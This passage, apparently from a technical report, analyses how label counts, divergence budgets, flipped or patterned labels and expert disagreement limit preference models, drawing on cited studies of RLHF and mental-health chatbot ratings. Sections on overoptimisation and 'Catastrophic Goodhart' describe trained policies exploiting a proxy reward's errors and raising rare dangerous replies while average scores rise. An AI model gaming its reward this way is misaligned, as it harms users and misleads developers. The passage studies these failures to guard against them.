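### A ceiling that depends on labels and divergence

A formula for dataset size came from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They imagine a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool usable as an answer. The developer has labels for M pairs of responses and allows the policy an average divergence of at most K from a starting policy whose choices are unrelated to the rewards.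 (This K has nothing to do with k, the number of ratings per item.) The policy's average gain in true reward then cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, and the proof treats them separately.

The limit from K holds however many labels there are. Under the starting policy, the average gain is zero. A standard inequality from information theory restricts how far an average can shift when the probabilities behind it move by a divergence of K. For normally distributed rewards it gives, for any positive number t,

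gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. For a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared responses are usable. Even if their rewards were known exactly, a policy could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m). The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

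The argument counts different responses, so a second rating of the same pair does not raise the ceiling. M therefore corresponds to N, the number of items, not to N × k. Second ratings can still bring a policy closer to the ceiling when labels are noisy.

With p = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Comparisons (M) | log(1 + 2pM), in nats | Ceiling on the average gain | Candidates (n) at which best-of-n reaches that divergence |
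|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.47σ | 56 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.26σ | 545 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.90σ | 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.45σ | 54,000 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 20%, and the next tenfold increase adds 14%. The formula contains p and M only as a product, so increasing the overlap tenfold would raise the ceiling as much as collecting ten times as many labels.

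Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large, if the developer takes a fixed set of about √(2M) responses and compares every pair. Their guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. With p = 0.01, that means at least 80,000 comparisons, far more than most expert projects could afford.

### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with an updated version of the 2022 set-up. A preference model with 70 billion parameters, used in place of people, labelled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts, about a third of them on coding. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and used the proxy to pick the best of n. They varied n and recorded the highest average gold reward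 each proxy reached.

For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks (R²), compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Across all three sizes, the √(log M) curve had an R² between 97% and 99% when the labels contained no noise. When the labels were instead drawn at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, R² fell slightly, to about 95% to 96%. Replacing best-of-n with a reweighting of the responses that approximates ideal reinforcement learning gave similar results.

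In this set-up, there is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with the number of labels. The exact formula is less certain. Log M fitted about as well as its square root for the smallest proxy, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies when labels were noise-free. The choice matters little for planning, because under either formula each tenfold increase in labels adds about as much as the one before, or slightly less. The good fit from 600 comparisons upwards also suggests that the 2,000 threshold was specific to the older set-up.

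The fit supports the theory's formula better than its explanation of why the formula holds. In the theory, a label on one response gives no information about the reward of another. But the training comparisons included no responses to the test prompts, so the theory, taken literally, would predict no gain. The overlap p must therefore represent how well labels generalise from one prompt to another, which a developer can't look up. The 0.01 in the table is only an illustration.

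The number of prompts also grew with the number of labels. Each prompt had 300 pairs, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts. An expert project would more likely label one or two pairs for each of several thousand prompts, and the experiment doesn't show how the gain would grow in that case.

### Setting a divergence budget

As a practical rule, the permitted divergence K should grow with the logarithm of the label count. If K stays well below log(pM), the policy misses gains that the labels could support. If K goes well above it, the ceiling no longer rises, and further optimisation mostly exploits the proxy's errors. A team that collects ten times as many labels can allow about 2.3 more nats (log 10), which in best-of-n means about ten times as many candidates.

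The rule doesn't provide a starting value, because p is unknown and divergence under reinforcement learning is on a different scale. The fits don't test the rule directly either, because they concern the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to locate each peak, but a developer would need human judgments of the policy's replies.

Bai and colleagues used a check that needs no new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored its replies with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. A developer could stop training near the point where the scores diverge. However, the check leaves only half the labels for the model used in training, and it misses any error both models share.

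Saving some labels for later also helps. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues compared two assistants, each trained with about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. The first assistant's comparisons came mostly from early models. The second's came in equal parts from early models, best-of-n replies, and replies by policies already trained against a preference model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

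Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of labelling and training with small models, using 1,000 prompts per round, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Training the preference model on the combined labels from all rounds worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. A team that can collect 6,000 expert labels would do well to reserve a substantial share for replies from its trained policy.

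### Simulated raters and rare harms

A gold model is in effect a single rater (R = 1). Its labels were either perfectly consistent or randomly noisy, whereas clinicians can disagree systematically. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really intend. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work. Their prompts were general chat requests, so the slope for crisis conversations is unknown.

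The law also concerns average reward. A policy that improves 99% of its replies by one standard deviation and makes the other 1% worse by ten still gains 0.89 standard deviations on average. Limiting divergence from the starting model would not prevent this. If the starting model gives a certain dangerous reply once in a million times and the trained policy gives it once in a hundred, that change alone adds only 0.08 nats of divergence.

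Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that training with a KL penalty can fail to improve even average quality. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, some policies can score arbitrarily high while being no better than the starting model. The preference models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they caution that future ones might not.

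## What wrong and inconsistent labels cost

A psychiatrist near the end of a long session may misread a reply or click the wrong button, so the dataset records the opposite of her real judgment. The share of labels reversed this way is the flip rate, ε. How much these flips degrade the preference model depends on whether they occur at random or cluster on certain kinds of reply.

### Random flips shrink the signal

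Suppose careful raters would prefer response A with probability p. A label favours A in two cases: the rater meant A and no flip occurred, or she meant B and the label flipped. So

recorded share for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If a fraction ε < 0.5 of labels is flipped at random, the majority preference stays the same, but its margin over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 25% of labels flipped, a 73% preference for A appears in the data as 61.5%, so the margin falls from 23 percentage points to 11.5.

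The sampling error doesn't shrink with it. A share estimated from m labels has a standard error of up to 0.5/√m, with or without flips. For the lead to equal two standard errors, a developer needs about 19 labels on comparisons like this one if the labels are clean, 76 if 25% are flips and 470 if 40% are. In general, matching clean data takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels:

| Flip rate | Signal left | Labels needed per clean label | Clean labels that 6,000 labels are worth |
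|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 | 3,840 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 | 2,160 |
| 25% | 50% | 4 | 1,500 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 | 960 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 | 240 |

At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information. The flip rate counts only errors beyond ordinary differences of opinion. When two responses are 1 point apart, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 27% of raters will choose the lower-scoring one. Those labels are not errors, because their share shows that the gap is 1 point and not 3.

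Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a formal version of this result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on the comparisons without a separate preference model. Their error bound has the same √(d/n) factor as that of Zhu and colleagues, multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε), so keeping the error constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. They assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped and that the developer knows this probability.

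### Why flipping 30% of the labels can cost so little accuracy

Experiments seem to contradict such a large multiplier. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, preference models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy across four datasets. In most of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, they kept more than 90%.

Percentages of peak accuracy make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing gives 50%. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of that leaves 66.5%, but keeping 79% leaves about 55%, only 5 points better than guessing.

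Even so, the typical loss is small because the learning curve is shallow. Flipping 30% of the labels is equivalent to dividing their number by 6.25, or halving it 2.6 times. At the 1 to 2 points per doubling measured on general-purpose data, that is a loss of about 3 to 5 points. The curve for the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF is steeper, and the same calculation gives a loss of 6 to 12 points. On that dataset, Shen and colleagues' models kept 85% to 94% of their peak, which would be a loss of 4 to 12 points if the peak were 80%.

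The calculation doesn't explain the worst result, in which a 7-billion-parameter model kept only 78.9% on HH-RLHF while the other three models kept 89% to 93%. That dataset may have contained many wrong labels before any were flipped. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates of more than 25%. If 25% of labels are already wrong, randomly flipping 30% of all labels raises the total to only 40%, because some flips correct wrong labels (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4). Flip experiments on public data therefore measure the effect of the added flips, not the effect of all the errors in the data.

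Wrong labels do more harm in a small expert dataset. Shen and colleagues' datasets had roughly 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons, equivalent to about 5,000 to 32,000 clean labels after dividing by 6.25 to account for flipped labels. A clinical project with 6,000 labels and the same flip rate would have the equivalent of only 960, and at that size losing labels lowers the model's accuracy much more. If 60 of the 6,000 comparisons involved a severe case, those 60 would be equivalent to about 10 clean labels.

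Pretraining probably helps too. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, 2025) trained a small image network from scratch to prefer the larger of two handwritten digits. With 10,000 pairs and the usual preference loss, flipping 30% of the labels lowered its accuracy from 89.8% to 66.2%. The network went through the data a hundred times, which would have given it many chances to memorise wrong labels.

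Im and Li give a theoretical reason why some tasks tolerate more flipped labels than others. In their analysis, a model represents the two kinds of example as two clusters of points. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error stays close to zero until the flip rate, ε, comes near 50%. If they overlap, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Im and Li tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements, each expressing a behaviour an AI system might have. Accuracy fell at a lower flip rate on the set about a desire to remove safety precautions, whose clusters were closer together. Two behaviours are limited evidence, but separation takes little work to measure before paying experts. Separation also depends on the model. On the safety set, the instruction-trained version of Llama had the widest separation of the three models they compared and tolerated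 flips best.

### Lost confidence and safety thresholds

Random flips shrink the gap between two responses' scores, but on average they don't change which response scores higher, and accuracy depends only on that. With 30% flips, a comparison on which careful raters would agree 95% of the time has a recorded majority of only 68%. A preference model that fits the recorded labels will learn a gap of 0.76 points where the true gap is 3, and 0.83 where it is 5. No recorded majority can exceed 70%, so a serious danger and a moderate one end up with almost the same gap.

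This matters once a developer attaches a rule to the score. Suppose an assistant may send a draft only if the model gives at least a 90% probability that clinicians would prefer it to a fixed fallback reply. If the model's confidence can't exceed 70%, no draft passes. Or suppose the rule blocks any draft that scores at least 2 points below the fallback. With clean labels, it would block drafts that at least 88% of clinicians would rank below the fallback. With 30% of labels flipped, no gap reaches 2 points, so the rule blocks nothing. In both cases, the model's accuracy could look normal.

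A calibration test may not reveal the problem either. If the test labels have the same flip rate, 68% of them will agree with a model that predicts 68%. Flipping labels even improved calibration for Shen and colleagues, because it pulled an overconfident model's predictions towards 50%. They point out that a model that always predicts the average has a calibration error of zero. To set a threshold, a developer therefore needs some test labels with very few errors.

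When the flip rate is known, a corrected loss can restore the scale. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the usual loss with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for its reverse] / (1 − 2ε)

If the model favours the better response in a pair by 1 point, the usual loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one. With ε = 25%, the corrected loss is −0.19 for the correct label and 1.81 for the flipped one. Weighting these by 75% and 25% gives 0.31, the same as with clean data. But the difference between the two values has doubled from 1 to 2, so individual labels affect the model more. The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost information, so the developer still needs four times as many labels as with clean data.

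The correction also depends on the right value of ε, the label error rate. Suppose a developer assumes 30% when the true rate is 20%. A 95% preference appears in the data as 77%, and the developer corrects it to (0.77 − 0.30)/0.40, which is more than 100%. Training will then keep widening the gap between the two responses' scores without limit.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. They trained a preference model, optimised a policy against it, and had a sentiment classifier score the policy's reviews from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.78 with the usual loss, 0.94 with the corrected loss and 0.99 with clean labels. This was an easy test, because they kept only pairs whose true scores clearly differed. On harder data, Nishimori and colleagues found no benefit from the DPO version of the corrected loss, even though they supplied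 the true flip rate. With 40% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, replies from the model trained with it beat the reference replies 55.2% of the time, compared with 55.5% for ordinary DPO.

Nishimori and colleagues instead propose losses that don't require the flip rate. They use symmetric losses, in which the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse always add up to the same constant K. If z is the gap in favour of the intended choice, the average loss under random flips is

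(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

Since εK is the same for every model, the model with the lowest loss on flipped labels also has the lowest loss on clean ones. One such loss, 1/(1 + e^z), never exceeds 1, so a few labels that strongly contradict the model have limited influence. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, a model trained with this loss reached a win rate of 60.7%. Its lead over ordinary DPO was about 5 points, up from 3 with no labels flipped. An AI judge decided the wins based on helpfulness, not safety.

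Nishimori and colleagues note that symmetric losses recover only the ranking, not the size of the score gaps or the probabilities. A developer who wants a safety threshold must therefore calibrate the scores separately.

### The agreement ceiling

Developers rarely know the flip rate, but they can estimate it from how often raters disagree. Suppose two raters make independent errors and each is right with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

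agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

One well-known project reported 73% agreement between raters. This gives 2a − 1 = √(2 × 0.73 − 1) = 0.68, so each rater's accuracy, a, is 84% and the flip rate is about 16%. A perfect preference model tested against one rater's labels would score 84%, the agreement ceiling, because it would disagree with her whenever she was wrong.

For comparisons in shuffled order, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1. In this calculation it equals (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the label error rate, so matching one clean label takes 1/kappa noisy labels. That is 2.2 labels at 73% agreement and 5 at a kappa of 0.2.

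Errors in the test labels distort the results as well. A model that is right with probability t appears right with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)t. Under these assumptions, a measured accuracy of 73% means a true accuracy of 84%, the same as a single rater's, and a measured 80% means 94%. Differences between models also shrink, so a true lead of 3 points shows up as 2. Detecting that lead takes about 2.2 times as many test labels as it would with error-free labels.

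The 84% ceiling is the most favourable reading of 73% agreement. If raters were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%). Even the best model could only guess on the evenly split pairs, so its ceiling would be 73%. If raters judge independently, the ceiling lies between these two values, but its exact position can't be determined from the agreement rate alone. A developer can learn more by giving the same pairs to many raters. If disagreement comes from careless mistakes, a small minority will dissent on most pairs. If it comes from close calls, raters will split evenly on some pairs and agree unanimously on others.

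The calculation also counts any mistake that raters share as a correct label, because they agree when they make it.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose a panel of clinicians tends to prefer replies that refer the user elsewhere, even when staying in the conversation would be safer. They choose the wrong reply 70% of the time on the 10% of comparisons where this matters, and make random errors 10% of the time on the rest. The overall flip rate of 16% looks manageable, but on the affected comparisons 1 − 2ε is −0.4. The signal is reversed, so a model that fits the labels well will learn to prefer the more dangerous reply there.

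When raters are more likely than not to mislabel a comparison, collecting more labels makes the majority vote less accurate. With five independent labels on an affected comparison, the majority is right 16% of the time, and with 25 it is right less than 2% of the time. A model that reproduced the mistake would score higher on a test set labelled by the same panel.

Flipped labels can make a preference model less accurate even when fewer than half the labels for any type of reply are wrong. If raters mislabel 5% of comparisons for most replies but 40% for long ones, the labels shrink the score gaps for long replies much more than the rest. A model with a single set of weights has to fit all the gaps together, so it may give the most weight to the wrong qualities.

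Some patterned errors are easy to deal with, such as a tendency to pick whichever response appears first. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, if the chance of a flip depends only on which position holds the better response, randomly swapping the positions turns the errors into ordinary random flips. For example, if the first response is better in 80% of pairs and raters mislabel only half of the other 20%, the result is a uniform flip rate of 10%. Swapping doesn't help with a bias towards long or cautious replies, because the length and caution move with the reply. Nishimori and colleagues leave errors that depend on content to future work, but observe that in practice raters are more likely to confuse similar responses.

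### What correction can recover

The methods above treat every label as equally trustworthy. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) tries to identify which labels are wrong. Its method gives each comparison a weight, where 1 counts the label as recorded, ½ gives it no influence and 0 reverses it. It first trains a model on all the labels as recorded, then repeatedly lowers the weights of labels that the trained model strongly contradicts and retrains.

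Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can identify flips with one rating per comparison. Even if the true scores were known and flips were as likely as correct labels, the best possible guess about whether a given label is a flip would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), which is 27% for a gap of 1 point and 5% for a gap of 3. A surprising label on a close pair may be a slip or a genuine minority opinion, and one rating isn't enough to tell which. Finding every flip among n labels requires gaps of about log n. For 6,000 labels that is 8.7 points, at which raters would disagree only about once in 6,000 judgments.

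Luo and colleagues tested the correction in simulations where they knew the true weights. In one version, the label flips were random. In the other, they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as a clinician's errors might depend on a reply's length. The direction error below is the angle between the learned and true weights, which affects how the model ranks responses. The total error also includes mistakes in scale.

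| Training method | Direction error, random flips | Total error, random flips | Direction error, patterned flips | Total error, patterned flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.150 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.167 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.383 | 0.632 | 0.591 | 0.666 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate for all | 0.383 | 0.406 | 0.592 | 0.556 |
| Reliability weighting | 0.378 | 0.381 | 0.566 | 0.526 |

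The table shows averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%. Under random flips, the corrected loss removed much of the error in scale but didn't improve the direction, which may be why Nishimori and colleagues saw no benefit from it. Patterned flips produced a much larger direction error, and reliability weighting removed only about 6% of the extra error compared with correct labels. The result for patterned flips is the most important one in the table for a safety preference model, although it comes from a simple linear model with artificial data.

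Reliability weighting did better on a real language model, but the labels were flipped at random. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and measured how often its replies beat those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, the win rate was 34.5% for ordinary DPO, 40.0% for the corrected loss and 55.1% for reliability weighting. A separate preference model, not people, judged the replies.

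Finding the flipped labels can't account for all of that success, because reliability weighting won 52.8% of the time even with no added flips. When flips were added, it flagged only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the other labels, so at most half of the labels it flagged were added flips. Some of the gain may come from giving less weight to errors already in UltraFeedback, or simply to labels that are hard to fit.

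Reliability weighting is also risky when expertise is scarce, because it gives less weight to labels that contradict the pattern in most of the others. If one psychiatrist in a panel recognises a subtle warning sign that her colleagues miss, it will discount her labels. Luo and colleagues' guarantees require the first round of training to point in roughly the right direction, and they acknowledge that a minority of labels flipped in a consistent pattern can prevent that.

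Finding a shared bias therefore requires labels from people who don't share it. Suppose a second group has the same 10% rate of random errors as the referral-prone panel but not its tendency to prefer referrals. If this group judges 20 of the affected comparisons and 20 others, the two groups should disagree on about 13 of the affected comparisons and 4 of the others. Those 40 extra labels would be enough to expose the problem if the developer already suspected which comparisons to check. A random sample of 40 would contain only about four affected comparisons.

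## How far experts agree about what is safe

When two groups of clinicians choose differently, a developer can't tell from the labels alone which group is right. The difference may come from slips and unclear instructions, which the developer can reduce, or from different views of good care, which better instructions can't settle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by having three psychiatrists rate the same AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems, measuring how far the ratings agreed, and then interviewing the psychiatrists about their reasons.

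### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The researchers varied how severe each user's problem was and how openly the user described it. A heavy drinker might say that he drinks far more than he used to, or only that his evenings have become more elaborate. The messages covered ten risks, including supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions and encouraging further drug use. The researchers collected 90 responses each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

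The three psychiatrists each rated all 360 responses without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 1,080 annotations. They scored each response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and comparing practice ratings.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean rating, A | Mean rating, B | Mean rating, C |
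|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
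| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

A single psychiatrist's ratings were unreliable on every factor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability of six factors above 0.40, the level Jafari and colleagues treat as fair, but not that of boundaries or likelihood of harm.

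The ICC depends on the responses as well as the raters. Four capable chatbots wrote these responses, and most ratings for harm were near the safe end of the scale. When responses differ little, small disagreements make up most of the variation, much as rare harms lower kappa. The typical rating was about half a point from the mean of the three ratings, which is modest on a 5-point scale but large compared with the differences between the responses.

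### Strictness and ranking

The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries means that ratings of the same response differed more than ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Jafari and colleagues describe a pattern in which one rater systematically scored high where others scored low. A difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If two raters give every response a 4 and a third gives every response a 2, alpha is −0.5, even though they never disagree about which response is better. This happens because two ratings of the same response always come from different people, whereas two ratings drawn at random sometimes come from the same person and match.

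The real ratings came close to this. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2 for boundaries, while A used 3, 4 and 5. Jafari and colleagues also report that C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A had rated 4. That is close to C's rate for all responses, so it adds little evidence that the two ranked responses in opposite orders.

The distinction matters for preference labels because a rater's strictness doesn't affect which of two responses they pick as safer. Jafari and colleagues collected ratings, not comparisons, and their ICC counts a consistent gap in strictness as disagreement. Their coefficients may therefore understate how often the psychiatrists would agree on the safer response in a pair. Differences in strictness still affect a safety classifier or a cut-off score. If a developer required at least a 3 for boundaries, nearly every response would pass by A's ratings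 and nearly every one would fail by C's.

Strictness explains only part of the disagreement. C gave the lowest ratings for empathy and boundaries but the highest for both harm factors. Under the printed rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C found the responses the least harmful but also the least adequate as care. Jafari and colleagues read the high harm scores as signs of more harm and conclude that C was severe throughout. The rubric and the average scores both make the first reading more likely. If high scores meant more harm, the averages would imply that all three psychiatrists judged ordinary chatbot replies to be close to lethal.

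On that reading, C and A could agree about each factor of a reply and still prefer different replies. If one reply were slightly safer and the other much warmer, the choice would depend on how much weight each psychiatrist gives to warmth.

### Where the disagreement was widest

Jafari and colleagues also measured disagreement as the average distance, in scale points, of the ratings from their mean. This was 0.598 for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. They present suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although the figure for hallucinations was 0.602, about the same as for suicidal thoughts. Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm.

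The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because each category had only 36 responses and picking categories from the top and bottom of a list of ten tends to exaggerate the difference. The result is somewhat surprising, since clinicians have firmer guidance on suicide than on how a chatbot should talk about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive an AI system should be.

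Disagreement also depended on which model wrote the response. For boundaries, disagreement was 0.921 points on GPT-5's responses and 0.758 on Grok-4's. A developer who measures agreement on one assistant's replies can't assume that experts will agree as much on the next version's.

### Three clinical outlooks

In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, each psychiatrist described a consistent way of judging responses. Psychiatrist A, who treats children and adolescents, first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly content with one that couldn't. B, who treats adults, cared most about whether the user would seek help, and counted a safe but cold response as a failure if it made the person close the chat. C, who treats both groups, stressed that a response suited to one culture might be wrong for another, and that the chatbot can't identify who is reading.

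These outlooks led to different standards for boundaries. C gave a high score only when the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues treat this as a conflict of values that averaging the scores can't resolve.

The rubric's wording may have widened the 1.69-point gap between A and C. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role, while a 2 describes a response that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A response that recommends a therapist, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C apparently gave more weight to the missing disclaimer, and A to the lack of overstepping. Asking separate yes/no questions about the disclaimer and overstepping would probably have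 removed much of the gap. Someone would then have to decide how much a missing disclaimer matters, and A and C do seem to disagree about that.

Jafari and colleagues argue that with an ICC as low as 0.087, a label reflects the rater's outlook more than the response, so a preference model trained on such labels learns the raters' habits. They advise developers to calculate reliability for each factor before averaging anything, to ask experts to state their clinical outlook before they start, and to store that outlook with each label. They also say that strong disagreement about a response should prompt human review or more cautious behaviour. A crisis line could give more weight to experts whose outlook suits its callers, but developers of a general assistant don't know who will write to it next, and Jafari and colleagues leave that problem open.

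Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to experts' preferences can hide disagreement among them. If half of the experts always prefer the reply with a disclaimer and the other half always prefer the one without, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is zero, the same as if every expert had been indifferent.

### Studies that reached better agreement

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports far more consistent ratings on an equally dangerous subject. It tests VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Two psychologists, two counsellors and two marriage and family therapists at Spring Health, a mental health company, rated 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. Three of the six clinicians rated each conversation.

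The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items covering five dimensions: whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human care, held a supportive conversation and respected the limits of AI. The worst item in each dimension determined whether that dimension counted as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm or not relevant. For example, if the user hinted at suicidal thoughts and the chatbot never asked about them directly, that automatically counted as high potential for harm, so the clinician had to notice the omission but not decide how serious it was.

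Three clinicians rated 90 conversations on five dimensions, and all three gave the same rating in 336 of the 450 cases. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). But in 63 of the 229 pairs of conflicting ratings, one clinician saw best practice and the other saw high potential for harm. The clinicians disagreed most about guidance to human care, where best practice combines crisis resources, encouragement to seek professional help, attention to barriers and coping strategies.

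Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, narrowed the questions further. They took 16 descriptions of delusions or hallucinations from clinical literature, turned them into user messages and collected responses from four models. Two raters answered seven yes/no questions about each response, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Their kappa was 0.80. Neither rater had clinical training, so this isn't evidence of agreement between experts, but three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists helped the researchers develop the questions. The researchers also tried the questions on spare examples and rewrote the ones that produced poor agreement.

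Reese and colleagues cite an even higher figure, a kappa of 0.96, reached by two raters in earlier work by Moore and colleagues. The raters were checking judgments on yes/no questions, which Moore and colleagues wrote separately for each user message.

| | Eight-factor ratings | VERA-MH | Psychosis questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters (R) | 3 psychiatrists | 6 clinicians from one company | 2 people without clinical training |
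| Items (N) | 360 single responses | 90 conversations | 64 single responses |
| Ratings per item (k) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Form of question | Eight 5-point scales | 30 specific items, grouped into four categories on five dimensions | Seven yes/no questions |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after each set of 30 conversations | Trial ratings, followed by rewording |
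| Pooled agreement | Alpha 0.147 | Alpha 0.77 | Kappa 0.80 |

The pooled figures overstate agreement for all three sets of raters. High potential for harm made up 1.5% of the VERA-MH ratings for noticing risk and more than half of those for asking about it. Clinicians who agreed only that chatbots usually notice risk and often fail to ask about it would therefore score well above zero on the pooled measure, even if they disagreed about which conversations the chatbots had failed in. The psychiatrists' pooled alpha of 0.147 is also higher than their alpha on seven of the eight factors. Bentley and colleagues note that agreement varied between dimensions and that the estimates for single dimensions were less precise. But the gap between 0.147 and 0.77 is too wide for pooling alone to explain.

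Agreement could also have been inflated because a finding of no suicide risk on the first dimension automatically made the other four irrelevant, so one agreement counted as five. Bentley and colleagues recalculated alpha without those automatic ratings and also tried a version that counts near misses as smaller disagreements. The results stayed between 0.76 and 0.81.

The form of the questions is the most likely explanation for the high agreement. Krause and Chang's advertising experts, who also applied written policies, reached kappas of about 0.8. The extra context clinicians get from whole conversations probably doesn't account for it, since practice ratings for VERA-MH were less consistent when chatbots wrote longer, more complicated replies. Feedback between sets didn't visibly raise agreement either. Alpha fell from 0.81 after the first set to 0.77 by the end, although it might have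 fallen further without the feedback. Because the studies differed in several ways at once, we can't say exactly how much each difference contributed.

Coefficients from other projects may not measure how far experts agree on individual responses. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) had three people with psychiatric training rate responses to 1,000 conversations on 5-point scales. The ICCs compare the experts with AI judges, using each model's average score over all the conversations. Averaging hides most disagreement about particular responses, so the ICCs don't show whether two psychiatrists would agree on one reply.

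### What a rubric settles in advance

A specific rubric produces agreement partly by settling questions that raters would otherwise decide for themselves. Under VERA-MH, a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI is suboptimal but has low potential for harm. Psychiatrists A and C disagreed about almost exactly this point. If both used the VERA-MH form, they could tick the same item and give the same rating, though C might still think it too lenient.

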